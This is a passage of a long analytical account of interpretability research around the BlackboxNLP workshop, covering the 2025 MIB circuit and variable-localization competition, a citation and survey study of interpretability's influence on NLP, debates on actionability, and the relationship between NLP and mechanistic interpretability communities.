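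The baseline also varied between laboratories. Mondorf and colleagues warned that they could not reproduce it precisely on the public test. The benchmark's CPR on that test is 1.85 for GPT-2 on indirect objects, while Nikankin and colleagues got 2.49 with nominally the same approach, attribution patching with greedy selection. That difference of 0.64 is larger than any gain over the baseline in the table. Different settings may explain it, but small improvements between papers mean little until someone identifies which settings are responsible.

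Comparisons within one laboratory avoid this problem, and in those, better selection brought only small gains. On the public test, the methods Nikankin and colleagues chose beat their greedy baseline in four of six settings on each measure, but CMD improved by at most 0.003.

The organizers concluded that there was no clear winner, since the best method depended on the measure. They also wrote that every entry matched or beat even the strongest baselines, which overstates the results. Path scoring did well on GPT-2, but its CMD for Qwen on indirect objects was 0.57, much closer to the random ranking (0.72) than to the best baseline (0.01). Only Nikankin and colleagues submitted circuits for Gemma and Llama, so the competition provides little evidence about whether the ensembles work on larger models. The organizers also did not compare how much compute the methods used, although researchers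 use attribution patching mainly because it needs little.

### Swapping a variable

In the second problem, entrants had to find a variable inside the model, such as the carry in an addition. There is a carry in 17 + 25 but not in 13 + 25. If researchers have found where the model stores the carry, they can run the model on 13 + 25 and insert the carry from 17 + 25 without changing anything else. The model should then answer 48 instead of 38, because the units digit is still 8 and the tens digit is now 1 + 2 + 1.

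This is the interchange intervention that Geiger and colleagues had used on BERT in 2020, except that it no longer has to replace a whole internal state. The entrant supplies a function F that rewrites the state h as a list of features, its inverse F⁻¹, and the set of features Π that supposedly hold the variable. For a base input b and a counterfactual input c, the new state is

h′ = F⁻¹(F(h_b) with the features in Π taken from F(h_c)).

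The score is the percentage of examples in which the model then gives the answer the correct procedure predicts. The organizers also call this faithfulness, but it is a different quantity from f.

The benchmark's best existing method was distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger had also helped to develop. DAS uses examples of successful swaps to learn a rotation of the internal state, so that a few of the new dimensions carry the variable. A team led by Lea Hirlimann entered two extensions of DAS. Both add a non-linear function during training, and one also adds a small neural network.

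The next table shows the scores Arad and colleagues reported for Llama-3.1, averaged over its layers. The first two columns of figures come from a baseline that learns which units of the state to swap. These units are either neurons (the ordinary dimensions of the state) or features from a sparse autoencoder.

| Variable | Neurons | Sparse autoencoder features | DAS | Better of the two entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
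| City's continent | 68 | 64 | 75 | 84 |
| City's country | 53 | 50 | 58 | 70 |
| City's language | 58 | 55 | 63 | 72 |
| Carry in addition | 47 | 38 | 54 | 53 |
| Position of the right option | 66 | 58 | 77 | 81 |
| Letter of the answer | 86 | 80 | 94 | 95 |

The new methods gained 9 to 12 points over DAS on facts about cities and much less elsewhere. They made no progress on the carry. The multiple-choice results also rest on a test set of only 50 questions.

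### Sparse features against plain neurons

The benchmark's creators had already concluded that sparse autoencoder features were no better than neurons for this purpose, and the organizers' figures support that conclusion. Averaged over layers, the features scored 1 to 12 points lower than neurons in all 12 comparisons, six on Llama and six on Gemma.

This result is awkward for autoencoders, since the main justification for using them is that single neurons respond to several unrelated things. One possible explanation is that an autoencoder never reproduces a state exactly, so information about the variable may be in the part it misses. Another is that its training doesn't use the variable researchers will later look for, so a variable that a person defines, such as the carry, may be spread over many features or have none of its own.

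The benchmark also does not test whether sparse autoencoders help people discover variables nobody had thought of, which is one reason to use them. Entrants knew in advance which variable they wanted and had examples of it. But a researcher who does not know what a model represents has no such examples and so cannot train DAS. The benchmark therefore gives good grounds for preferring DAS when the variable is known.

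### Does a high score mean that anyone understands the model?

A circuit in this competition is a list of connections, and it can have a faithfulness of 1 even if no one knows what any of the connections do. Yao and colleagues went further in their study of "is" and "are" in pythia-1b by describing what the neurons and the attention head contributed. MIB doesn't require such a description, which would be hard to grade automatically.

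One can reply that faithfulness is a minimum requirement. If a proposed circuit fails to reproduce a behaviour, even a convincing explanation of how it produces that behaviour is doubtful. This argument is good for CMD but weaker for CPR, which rewards circuits for leaving out harmful components that are part of how the real model works.

In experiments by Nikankin and colleagues, dropping connections with unreliable signs raised CPR on the validation data in all six settings but worsened CMD in four of them. For Qwen on indirect objects, CMD rose from 0.025 to 0.285. The team therefore used this filter when aiming for CPR and the minimum share of positive connections when aiming for CMD. Arad and colleagues suggested that removing inconsistent components may make a circuit behave more like the whole model, but these results are mostly evidence against that.

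Another finding from the same paper may matter more than the rankings. In early experiments, the optimizer found circuits with much higher total scores than the greedy procedure did, but those circuits were hardly more faithful. If the scores measured each connection's importance correctly, a higher total should have made the circuit more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues took this as a sign that attribution scores still differ from the connections' true importance.

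The second problem is that the function F may compute the variable itself. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to match networks to known procedures with linear and non-linear functions. Success with linear functions depended on the layer, which seemed to show where the network kept a variable, but this dependence disappeared with powerful non-linear functions. Arad and colleagues compared the problem to probes that memorize, because a sufficiently flexible F could "find" a variable that the model doesn't have.

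They therefore asked for more validation of the non-linear entry, even though it performed best overall. Two details make the result somewhat more credible. The simpler entry, without the extra network, did about equally well, so the gains don't seem to need much flexibility. The non-linear parts also operate only during training, so the final F may be no more powerful than an ordinary rotation. Running both methods on a network with random weights, as Zhang and Bowman did with probes, would be a more direct check.

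### Who took part

Only four teams entered, with ten methods between them. Eight of the nine members of the Munich team behind the ensembles were also on Hirlimann's team. The Technion team behind the selection methods included Dana Arad and Yonatan Belinkov, two of the workshop's organizers, and at least three of its members had helped create the benchmark. The private test set gave some protection against unfair advantage, but only path scoring and the two Munich entries came from people outside the organizing team.

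The competition's tasks and methods had more varied origins than its entrants. Wang, Conmy and others had introduced the indirect-object task in their work on GPT-2 Small, Neel Nanda had proposed attribution patching, and interchange interventions had appeared at BlackboxNLP in 2020. The two communities' methods now share a benchmark. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds AI safety research, helped fund both the organizers' report and the Technion entry. Nanda, Conmy and Rager did not enter, but so few teams took part that the competition cannot show whether the communities have merged or remain separate.

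The competition is better evidence about standards. Researchers can now test a new method on fixed tasks, with a hidden test set and a public leaderboard that the organizers have kept open, which is more than the field had in 2018. But most of the entrants' cells in the organizers' tables are empty, and the teams disagreed on the baseline's score.

### The 2026 challenge

In 2026 the organizers turned to rechecking published results, with the Reproducibility Challenge and the special track described earlier. Submissions to the challenge closed at the end of July. The 2026 calls don't mention a second contest between methods. The emphasis on rechecking results fits the weaknesses of the 2025 competition, as does the request in BlackboxNLP's call for papers that authors report effect sizes.

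Two of the challenge's seven references are posts on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish. One, by Wes Gurnee, is about errors in how sparse autoencoders reproduce a model's states. The other, by Nanda and two co-authors, is about the practical difficulties of "activation oracles", another interpretability tool. The organizers of an ACL workshop thus cited the mechanistic interpretability community's informal writing alongside conference papers, and used the criticisms in it to decide what needed rechecking.

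## Citation counts and a survey: how far the track's work reaches

The workshop's proceedings and 2025 competition are mostly work by specialists for other specialists. Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues studied whether the rest of NLP uses the results in *From Insights to Actions*, published at EMNLP 2024. They counted citations, surveyed 138 people, and sorted 585 papers by theme using their titles and abstracts.

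The citation and survey study was a response to critics who said that interpretability and analysis (IA) research seldom gives "actionable" insights, especially ones that help people improve models. Its definition of IA, like the track's, includes studies of how models behave as well as how they work inside. The results therefore describe the whole area and can't be applied to probing or circuits alone.

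### Building the citation graph

Mosbach and colleagues started with 9,248 papers that ACL and EMNLP published from 2018 to 2023. The ACL Anthology doesn't record a paper's track, so they collected the tracks from conference websites and, for five of the 12 conferences, from the program chairs. Track names had changed over the years, so the researchers merged them into 27 categories. Interpretability and Analysis (IA) was the sixth largest, with 477 papers.

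They then used Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, to find every paper that these papers cited and every paper that cited them. The resulting graph has 185,384 papers connected by 786,376 citations. For each citation, Semantic Scholar also automatically estimates whether the citing paper mentions the cited paper as background, uses its methods or compares results with it, and whether the cited paper was "highly influential" for the citing one.

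About 95 per cent of the papers in the graph come from outside the original set, so their track was unknown. To predict it, the researchers trained a classifier on the titles and abstracts of ACL and EMNLP papers from 2020 to 2023, and added BlackboxNLP papers as further examples of IA. The classifier assigned each paper to one of 11 tracks or to "Other". Its F1 score was 0.61, where 1 means no missed papers and no false alarms. Most of the papers it misclassified could plausibly have gone to the track it predicted.

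In two more checks specific to IA, the classifier recognized 82 of the 105 papers that survey respondents had suggested as IA work, and it agreed with the researchers' own reading of 488 out of 556 papers. In the second sample, it never wrongly labelled a paper IA but found only 42 per cent of the IA papers, which is consistent with finding 50 and missing 68.

However, the sample was not random. It consisted of the 50 most cited IA papers and 506 papers the researchers had selected as non-IA, apparently often using the classifier's own labels. Such a sample contains many of the classifier's misses and hardly any of its possible false alarms, so 42 per cent is a poor estimate of how much of the IA work in the whole graph the classifier found.

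Mosbach and colleagues accepted that the classifier would miss some IA papers because they expected the misses to make their positive results conservative. But the misses inflate the share of citations that come from outside the field, because a missed IA paper's citations of other IA papers count as outside citations.

### Growth and citations

The number of IA papers at ACL and EMNLP rose by 78 per cent, from 90 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, the largest increase for any track that existed in both years. But the 2023 figure includes a separate EMNLP track, "Language Modeling and Analysis of Language Models", which the researchers counted as IA. They don't report its size, and official track sizes are also missing, so these sources don't show how much the IA track grew without the merger.

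To compare citations between tracks, the researchers avoided totals, because a few famous papers can account for most of a field's citations. They used the Citation Success Index (CSI), the probability that a random paper from group A has more citations than a random paper from group B:

CSI = (pairs in which A's paper has more citations) / (all pairs).

Suppose three IA papers have 3, 10 and 40 citations, and three translation papers have 2, 5 and 12. The IA paper with 3 citations beats one translation paper, the one with 10 beats two, and the one with 40 beats all three. IA wins 6 of the 9 pairs, so its CSI is 67 per cent. If the most-cited IA paper had 4,000 citations instead of 40, the CSI would stay the same, but the average for IA papers would rise from about 18 to over 1,300.

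The table gives some of Mosbach and colleagues' scores comparing IA with other tracks. A score above 50 favours IA. The last row shows how many of the compared tracks IA beat.

| Compared track | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 78.5 | 69.7 | 71.8 | 73.9 |
| Machine translation | 58.8 | 54.1 | 57.2 | 57.1 |
| Machine learning | 59.2 | 49.9 | 43.9 | 51.4 |
| Question answering | 54.0 | 46.5 | 49.9 | 50.2 |
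| Ethics | — | 35.3 | 40.7 | 45.8 |
| Large language models | — | — | — | 29.1 |
| Tracks that IA beat | 16 of 17 | 8 of 17 | 11 of 17 | 18 of 20 |

The researchers concluded that IA papers have more citation impact than papers in other tracks. That holds for 2020 and 2023, but in 2021 IA beat fewer than half of the tracks. The strong 2023 result may also be partly due to the merged EMNLP track. Papers about large language models were especially popular that year, and those in the large language models track beat IA papers 71 per cent of the time. Adding similar papers to IA would raise its score, and several of its wins were so narrow that a small change could reverse them. IA's lead over older linguistic subjects such as syntax is much safer.

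Most citations to IA papers came from outside IA, according to the classifier, which suggests that the high citation counts are not mainly due to a small group of researchers citing one another. Better evidence comes from a smaller set limited to ACL and EMNLP papers, whose real tracks were known. Of the 2,283 citations to IA papers in that set, 846 (37.1 per cent) came from other IA papers and the other 62.9 per cent came from other tracks.

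This share needs a baseline, because IA papers made up only about 7 per cent of the papers with a known track from 2020 to 2023. On average, an IA paper cited other IA papers about eight times as often as a paper from another track did. But researchers in every subject favour their own literature, and by the classifier's labels, IA was near the middle of the range for how much a track's papers cite each other.

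Some tracks cited IA papers much more than others. Among papers whose track is known, 11.2 per cent of the references in the large language model track were to IA papers, compared with 1.3 per cent in sentiment analysis. Researchers working on efficient methods and machine learning also cited IA more than most. These subjects are close to the design and training of models, so one would hope that people working on them read research on how models behave. But a paper that analyses a language model could appear in either the large language model track or the IA track, so some of the citations between tracks are between people doing much the same kind of research.

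Mosbach and colleagues also measured betweenness centrality, which is high for papers that connect otherwise distant parts of the graph. If a translation paper cites a probing paper, and the probing paper cites a study of grammar, the probing paper may lie on the shortest path between the other two. For a paper v, the measure adds up

(shortest paths between s and t that pass through v) / (all shortest paths between s and t)

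over all pairs of other papers s and t. The median for IA papers since 2020 was 1.23 × 10⁻⁷, second only to the large language model track at 1.95 × 10⁻⁷. Such tiny values are useful only for comparison, and in some tracks the median was zero.

The ranking adds information beyond citation counts, since the correlation between centrality and citations was only 0.328. It supports the claim that IA papers connect different parts of NLP, but it is weak evidence of influence, because citing a paper as background creates the same connection as citing it for an essential method.

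### What other researchers take from the papers

To examine influence more directly, two of the researchers coded papers by theme. A paper could have several themes. They compared the IA papers that respondents had named more than once as influences with the most cited papers inside and outside IA.

| Group | Papers | Most common themes |
|---|---|---|
| IA papers named by respondents | 29 | Representation analysis 34%, new methods 24%, probing 24%, attention analysis 21%, interventions 17%, mechanistic interpretability 17%, attribution 17% |
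| Most cited IA papers | 50 | Analysis 40%, new methods 26% or 36%, evaluation 32%, explainability 20%, linguistics 16%, probing 16% |
| Most cited non-IA papers | 50 | New models 34%, new methods 32%, new data sets 24%, analysis 16% |

Mosbach and colleagues put the share of new methods among the most cited IA papers at 26 per cent in the main text and 36 per cent in an appendix, a difference of five papers.

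Interventions and mechanistic interpretability are prominent among the papers that survey respondents named, but not among the leading themes of the most cited IA papers. Of the 29 papers respondents named, seven involved probing and five involved interventions. The list of most cited papers covers only ACL and EMNLP, whereas respondents could name any work, including machine learning conference papers and blog posts. So by 2024 at least some people in NLP were drawing on causal work that a list based on ACL and EMNLP citations would miss.

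Other authors cited the influential IA papers mostly as background, less often for their methods, and least often to compare results. They cited the leading non-IA papers mostly for methods, which is unsurprising, since many of those papers introduced popular models or data sets, such as the language model BART and HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several steps of reasoning.

The researchers then looked at 456 papers that the classifier or the track records placed outside IA. Semantic Scholar had marked each as highly influenced by one of the ten most cited IA papers. Over 33 per cent proposed a new method. For example, several papers proposing new techniques for in-context learning (teaching a model a task through examples in the prompt) cited an analysis of what makes such examples work. Papers proposing new ways to reduce social bias cited CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, two data sets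 for measuring stereotypes in language models.

Mosbach and colleagues present these cases as counterexamples to the claim that IA work does not influence improvements to models, and the cases do show that it sometimes does. But a stereotype test measures a model's behaviour without explaining how the model produces it, so its success is weak support for research on internal mechanisms. Also, if most of the 68 IA papers that the classifier missed were in this group, about one in seven of the group's papers was IA work misclassified as non-IA.

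Among the 50 most cited non-IA papers, Semantic Scholar marked 22 as highly influenced by some IA work. From this, the researchers concluded that the most influential work in NLP acknowledges IA findings but is probably not driven by them. The conclusion is plausible, but the count can't establish it. There is no matching figure for another subfield, such as machine translation, to show whether 22 of 50 is a large share. Older papers also had less IA work to draw on, including HotpotQA, which came out in 2018, two years before the track began.

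### The survey

Mosbach and colleagues ran their survey from 19 March to 7 June 2024 and advertised it through their own networks, social media and mailing lists. Of the 138 people who responded, 61 per cent did not work on interpretability and analysis. PhD students were the largest group at 41 per cent. Five respondents were full professors, and one was a practitioner outside research.

In the survey, 133 respondents considered IA work important. Their most common reasons were understanding what models can and cannot do (90 per cent), explaining models to users (66 per cent) and making them more trustworthy (59 per cent). Half also chose improving what models can do.

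The figure of 133 is weak evidence about NLP as a whole, because people chose whether to answer a survey with its subject in the title. IA researchers made up 39 per cent of respondents but wrote only about 7 per cent of the papers with a known track. Respondents also judged importance in absolute terms, and one objected that useful work may still be a poor choice when time and money are limited.

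Questions about people's own habits are more informative. Among respondents outside IA, 60 per cent got research ideas from IA work, and 65 per cent had changed their view of models' capabilities and limits because of it. The figures for IA researchers were 91 and 77 per cent. The typical respondent outside IA used concepts such as probing "sometimes" in daily work. Only nine of the 138 reported no influence. The percentages would probably be lower in a random sample, but they show that a fair number of people outside IA do more with IA work than cite it.

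Respondents saw less value in IA for building models. Seventy-two per cent considered it very important for work on bias and social effects, and 63 per cent for work on reasoning and factual accuracy, but 31 per cent considered it unimportant for engineering large language models. Most agreed that NLP would have progressed more slowly over the previous five years without IA findings, but not that progress would have been impossible.

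Respondents who worked on IA, read a lot of it or often used its concepts rated its effect on progress lower than other respondents did. Mosbach and colleagues suggest that these people may know the field better, or that they may be judging the average paper while outsiders read only the famous ones. Self-selection doesn't easily explain the pattern, since one would expect people to favour their own subject.

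Forty-two people answered the survey question about what was missing. About ten of them (a quarter) mentioned a unified understanding, including one who wanted researchers to work towards a higher-level account and spend less time on "interesting individual behaviors". The next most common complaints were that the work wasn't useful in practice, didn't improve models or gave people nothing to act on. About four people (10 per cent) mentioned the lack of agreed, trustworthy methods. With so few answers, the complaints are better read as a list of concerns than as a ranking.

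The last complaint had been familiar at BlackboxNLP since 2018, and the 2025 competition was one attempt to address it. Mosbach and colleagues recommended standard methods. They also urged IA researchers to look for general truths about models, show how others could use their findings, and test their work with people and realistic tasks.

### The venues outside the count

The researchers started from papers at ACL and EMNLP, and left out those at NAACL, EACL and BlackboxNLP. They used BlackboxNLP papers to train the classifier but did not measure how often other researchers cite the workshop. They also did not start from machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, or from the blog posts where Anthropic and members of AI safety forums publish much of their work.

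A paper from one of these places could enter the graph if it cited an ACL or EMNLP paper or was cited by one. But if a NeurIPS paper on circuits cited an Anthropic post, that link would normally be missing. This gap affects the comparison between the two communities more than it affects anything else in the study, because Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute much of the current growth in interpretability research to the mechanistic interpretability community, whose members often publish in these places. Mosbach and colleagues acknowledge the omission and argue that their 477 papers are enough to represent IA research within NLP. That seems fair for the track, but the study doesn't measure the influence of BlackboxNLP or of the mechanistic interpretability community.

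No one appears to have repeated the citation study with papers published after 2023. Later researchers have addressed usefulness in other ways.

### Is the work actionable?

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) returned to the question in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. Their co-authors include Marius Mosbach and Mor Geva, who were first and last author on the 2024 study, and Saphra and Wiegreffe. The group calls interpretability work actionable if its insights lead people to decisions they would not have made otherwise, in pursuit of a goal other than interpretability, such as a more accurate or safer model.

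Citation data can hardly establish that IA research caused later work. A paper proposing a new method may cite an IA paper because it prompted the idea or because it offers a convenient justification for something already built. So even if a third of the highly influenced papers proposed new methods, we can't infer how many of those methods resulted from IA research.

Orgad and colleagues summarize the 2024 result less favourably than the original did. They say that interpretability papers have mostly conceptual impact and that most citations do not credit them with changes to training, architecture or evaluation. The large share of background citations fits this reading. But the 2024 researchers did not classify citations by this criterion, so the summary is partly an interpretation. It also plays down the new methods that were the 2024 researchers' main reply to critics.

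Orgad and colleagues rate work on concreteness, which is how exactly it specifies an action, and validation, which is how well anyone has tested that action. Much early research on circuits scores low on both, although later researchers could build on it. Orgad and colleagues blame the shortage of actionable work partly on publication standards, since a paper can succeed by introducing a new interpretability method without showing a use for it. They also point to practical obstacles. Many powerful models have private weights, and people outside the field often lack the expertise that the methods require.

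Some ACL-conference papers about how models work have led to techniques that other people could use. In 2021, for example, Geva and co-authors published a paper at EMNLP arguing that a transformer's feed-forward layers, which process each word's internal state separately, work like a memory in which a key retrieves a stored value. The paper had no specific application, but according to Orgad and colleagues, it pointed later researchers towards model editing, which changes particular weights to correct or remove a stored fact without retraining the whole model.

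Some of their other examples did not come from ACL conferences. For example, they credit research on induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue a pattern it has already seen, with influencing the design of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. That research came from Anthropic, so it supports the case for interpretability in general but doesn't count as an achievement of the IA track.

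There is also evidence against the usefulness of current methods. Orgad and colleagues cite AxBench, a 2025 benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning often steered language models better than interpretability methods did. They object that researchers usually compare interpretability methods only with one another, which can make a method look useful even when a well-written prompt would work better. The MIB competition had the same limitation because entrants did not have to show that finding a circuit or variable improved anything.

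Another of their figures comes from a 2025 ICML workshop on actionable interpretability. For 21.8 per cent of submissions, at least one reviewer objected that the work was not actionable enough. This is a poor estimate for the field. The workshop's subject would have attracted authors who cared about applications, which would lower the figure, but counting a paper after a single reviewer's objection would raise it.

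Researchers outside NLP seem to have little use for work on models' internals. In *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, Calderon and Reichart (2024) retrieved over 14,000 papers and used a language model to select about 2,000 on NLP interpretability and sort them by method. The model's labels matched those of human experts over 90 per cent of the time. Researchers in other fields rarely explained internal components, preferring SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each part of the input contributed to a prediction, or explanations in ordinary language.

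Calderon and Reichart argue that different people need different explanations. A doctor may want to know why a model made a prediction about one patient, and a circuit for subject-verb agreement doesn't help with that. But they also think SHAP and LIME are popular because their software is easy to use. Some of the gap might therefore close if internal methods became easier to apply. Calderon and Reichart's finding is compatible with the high citation counts reported by Mosbach and colleagues, who measured impact on NLP research and deliberately left out other fields.

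Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for evidence of use in 617 explainability papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in 2023 and 2024. They had a language model answer 20 questions about each paper. According to its answers, 76 per cent of the papers demonstrated or discussed a practical effect, but only 11 per cent included a study with users. The first figure includes papers that described a benefit without showing it, so it doesn't show how many explanations were useful. The researchers checked only 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88 per cent of them. They report similar broad trends for ACL papers, which suggests that the shortage of user studies extends to NLP.

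They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. About three-quarters reported that the methods had helped them moderately or significantly. Yet 44 per cent did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 24 per cent had not tested whether it was faithful to the model or had assumed that it was. People may therefore act on a wrong explanation and still feel that it helped. So adoption alone is a poor measure of success, and the workshop's long effort to validate its methods has practical value even when it produces no new tool.

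Researchers also disagree about whether actionability is the right test. David Bau, an invited speaker at BlackboxNLP in 2022, has defended curiosity-driven research, arguing that nobody can yet predict which techniques will be useful. Neel Nanda and co-authors favour choosing specific problems and measuring progress on them. Some researchers regard AI safety as the only practical goal that matters. Orgad and colleagues want to count improvements in performance as well as safety, and accept that exploratory work need not be immediately useful.

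Many respondents to the 2024 survey had already questioned the attempt to measure IA by its effect on NLP. "Without it, we're not doing science," one wrote. Moshkovitz and colleagues similarly exempt research on models' internals that aims at scientific understanding, and direct their criticism mainly at methods that claim to help users. So a study of how a network represents grammatical number needs no application to justify it, but claims about making models safer or more reliable still need evidence.

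## Participants' accounts: do the two communities meet here?

The fullest account of how the two communities get on comes from two participants, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who presented *Mechanistic?* at BlackboxNLP in Miami on 15 November 2024. The citation study is little help in judging this.

### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe asked what makes some interpretability research "mechanistic", a question that both newcomers and experienced researchers kept raising. They found four answers in use.

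| Sense | What counts as mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Explaining a network through causal mechanisms in its internal states |
| Broad technical | Any description of a model's internals, including its weights |
| Narrow cultural | Any research from the mechanistic interpretability community |
| Broad cultural | Any interpretability research in AI, especially on language models |

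The 2018 study of verb agreement by Giulianelli and colleagues is mechanistic in some of these senses but not others. Its probes alone would satisfy only the broad technical sense, but its intervention, which changed the LSTM's choice of verb, also satisfies the narrow technical sense. The study is not mechanistic in the narrow cultural sense because the researchers belonged to the NLP interpretability community.

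Some researchers want an even stricter technical definition, which requires a complete causal path from input to output. Induction heads would fail this test. Given "ABABA", they find an earlier "A" and attend to the "B" that followed it, but this doesn't explain how the model recognizes the repeating pattern or how it then predicts "B".

According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" around 2020 to separate the study of circuits from saliency maps, which then dominated research on image models and were attracting growing criticism. The contrast was real for image models, but researchers studying language models already used probes and causal interventions. When Olah's colleagues turned to language models in 2021, they did not engage with those researchers. Saphra and Wiegreffe therefore call the present confusion a historical accident.

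They also explain why NLP researchers later adopted the label. It excited students, and charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good, had given millions in grants. An ACL author may therefore call a paper "mechanistic" to join a popular conversation, so the label is poor evidence that the author works with anyone from the other community.

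### The claim of a failed approach

Saphra and Wiegreffe write that ACL and BlackboxNLP "have struggled to engage" the mechanistic interpretability community, whose members prefer machine learning conferences and new workshops of their own. In the slides for their talk, they claim more bluntly that members of that community "rarely attend" ACL conferences or BlackboxNLP, "despite outreach".

As former organizers, both women were well placed to know what the workshop had tried and how colleagues felt about the response. They also discussed the paper with Olah and Neel Nanda, whom they thank in the acknowledgments. Those discussions make a one-sided history less likely, though they don't mean either man agreed with it.

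Their experience is weaker evidence for "rarely", a claim about frequency, because they give no count of attendance or papers. During the talk they asked people who identified with each community to raise a hand, but the slides do not record the result, and people who stayed away could not be counted. Participants can also misremember simple facts. The paper calls Yonatan Belinkov a founder of BlackboxNLP, but he reviewed for the first workshop and became an organizer in 2019. This error is harmless here, but it is a reason to check dates, roles and numbers against the printed record and to rely on participants mainly for motives and for events with few other records.

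### An invitation and a panel

One of two attempts at contact in 2023 was Belinkov's public appeal on social media, which began "We are interested!" and asked mechanistic interpretability researchers to submit to ACL venues. He pointed out that all the main conferences had an interpretability track, and argued that meeting at common conferences would help the community grow even if people disagreed about methods. He also called BlackboxNLP the largest NLP workshop "for several years now". He didn't say by what measure, and the claim is hard to check without official sign-up figures after 2018.

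The second attempt was the panel on mechanistic interpretability at BlackboxNLP in Singapore on 7 December 2023. BlackboxNLP's schedule lists it from 5 to 6 p.m., after the closing remarks and awards. The program in the 2023 proceedings does not name the panellists, but Saphra and Wiegreffe cite the recording for a remark by Nanda, so he evidently spoke. They also cite the panel as one of the places where researchers asked what "mechanistic" meant, and report that the panel discussed the divide between the communities.

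According to them, Nanda conceded that mechanistic interpretability researchers had begun trying to publish at peer-reviewed machine learning conferences, but not at the specialized venues for NLP interpretability. They paraphrase him, so their account lacks his exact words and any reasons he gave. His concession is still better evidence than a complaint from an organizer would be, because he is a leading member of the community that had stayed away and had less reason to exaggerate its absence. He was himself an exception, since his paper with Lee and Wattenberg had been one of that morning's two talks.

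Antoine Bosselut, an NLP researcher and one of the two invited speakers, shared the organizers' interest. His talk, "From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Reasoning", described a search for small subnetworks that hold particular pieces of knowledge, which is close to looking for circuits. The audience could therefore hear about related work from a speaker with an ACL background before the panel began.

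### Why go elsewhere?

The mechanistic interpretability community's habits partly reflected its aims. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, distinguish the field mainly by its ambition to reverse engineer networks completely and its strong motivation from AI safety. Neither aim is specific to language. The organizers of a mechanistic interpretability workshop at the machine learning conference ICML in July 2024 invited work on vision, audio, protein folding and reinforcement learning as well as language models (ICML (2024)). A researcher who studied an image model one year and a language model the next would have had little reason to look first to a language conference.

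Saphra and Wiegreffe write that, until mid-2023, many members also shared most of their research outside conferences, on blogs, forums such as LessWrong and chat servers, or at invitation-only workshops. Some people in the AI safety community argued against publishing at all, because a better understanding of models might help others build dangerous ones. Others wanted more contact with academics.

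In a LessWrong post, the interpretability team at Conjecture, an AI safety company, summarized discussions among independent researchers and researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI, DeepMind and Conjecture, none of which is a university. The team said the post was neither a review of past work nor a research agenda, and warned that it might not represent everyone's views accurately. Few conferences would publish such a document, but when it was shared informally, people at several organizations could learn from it what the others were currently thinking.

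The ICML organizers credited much of the field's rapid growth to introductory guides, coding tutorials and free software. Newcomers can use these at once, whereas a conference paper usually assumes that the reader knows the field. But outsiders have to know where to look, and Bereska and Gavves complained that the most accessible introductions were scattered across blogs and lists. Many NLP researchers did not know that a second community was growing on the forums, and Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that forum members may have taken these researchers' absence for a lack of interest. People at BlackboxNLP could easily have concluded the same about the forum writers.

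Speed is another likely reason, although none of these statements names it. A blog post needs no reviewers. For the community's own workshop at ICML, the organizers closed submissions on 29 May 2024, promised decisions 25 days later, and held the workshop 59 days after the deadline. Authors who submit directly to the 2026 edition of BlackboxNLP wait 53 days for a decision and 103 days for the workshop. The years differ, and BlackboxNLP has to prepare proceedings, but a researcher who wanted to present work quickly would still notice the difference.

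### A rival workshop

The ICML workshop was the first on mechanistic interpretability at a major machine learning conference, according to the timeline in Saphra and Wiegreffe's slides. It took place less than four months before that year's BlackboxNLP.

| | ICML workshop, July 2024 | BlackboxNLP, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted work | 93 papers | 35 archival papers, 18 abstracts |
| Submissions | — | 91 |
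| Proceedings | None | Archival papers only |
| Invited speakers | David Bau, Asma Ghandeharioun, Chris Olah | Jack Merullo, Himabindu Lakkaraju |
| Organizers | Barez, Chan, Geiger, Geva, Nanda, Tegmark, Yin | Belinkov, Chen, Jumelet, Kim, Mohebbi, Mueller |

The new ICML workshop accepted more papers in its first year than BlackboxNLP received submissions in its seventh, but the two figures measure different things. The ICML organizers took submissions of four or eight pages, covered other kinds of model, and published no proceedings, so authors risked little by submitting. They also offered a first prize of 1,000 dollars. The number of submissions to the ICML workshop is missing, so its selectivity is unknown. Figures for similar workshops in 2025 and 2026 are also missing, so there is no trend to compare with BlackboxNLP's rise from 91 to 99 submissions.

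Authors also didn't have to choose between venues. ICML's organizers accepted work under review elsewhere, and a paper presented there in July could still go to a conference or to BlackboxNLP. Presenting at ICML second was harder, because the organizers refused papers that a peer-reviewed conference or journal had already published or accepted.

No one organized both workshops in 2024, but the ICML event included people with a background in NLP interpretability. Atticus Geiger, who had published on interchange interventions at BlackboxNLP in 2020, is on the workshop site's list of organizers, although ICML's *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* does not list him. Mor Geva had published at EMNLP, and David Bau had spoken at BlackboxNLP in 2022. Saphra sat on the panel with Geiger, Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind, and Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, which releases open models.

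NeurIPS's *Panel Discussion* (2024) also lists Geiger and Nanda on a panel that year with Fernanda Viégas and Jacob Steinhardt, at a workshop on interventions in large models. So some of the contact BlackboxNLP's organizers wanted was happening, but at machine learning conferences. NLP researchers helped run the ICML workshop. BlackboxNLP invited speakers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind but had no organizers from either company.

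The ICML organizers wrote that much of the work still took place in "relatively disparate circles", with researchers in industry and academia using slightly different notation and terms. Saphra and Wiegreffe also describe a separation, but they divide the field differently. They would place a university researcher who came to the subject through AI safety in the mechanistic interpretability community, while the ICML organizers would place the same person on the academic side.

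### Did the preprint rules keep people away?

Saphra and Wiegreffe name ACL's former limits on preprints as one practical obstacle. Preprints are versions of papers that authors post online before or during review. Reviewers at ACL conferences are not supposed to know who wrote a paper, and a preprint with names on it makes this easy to find out.

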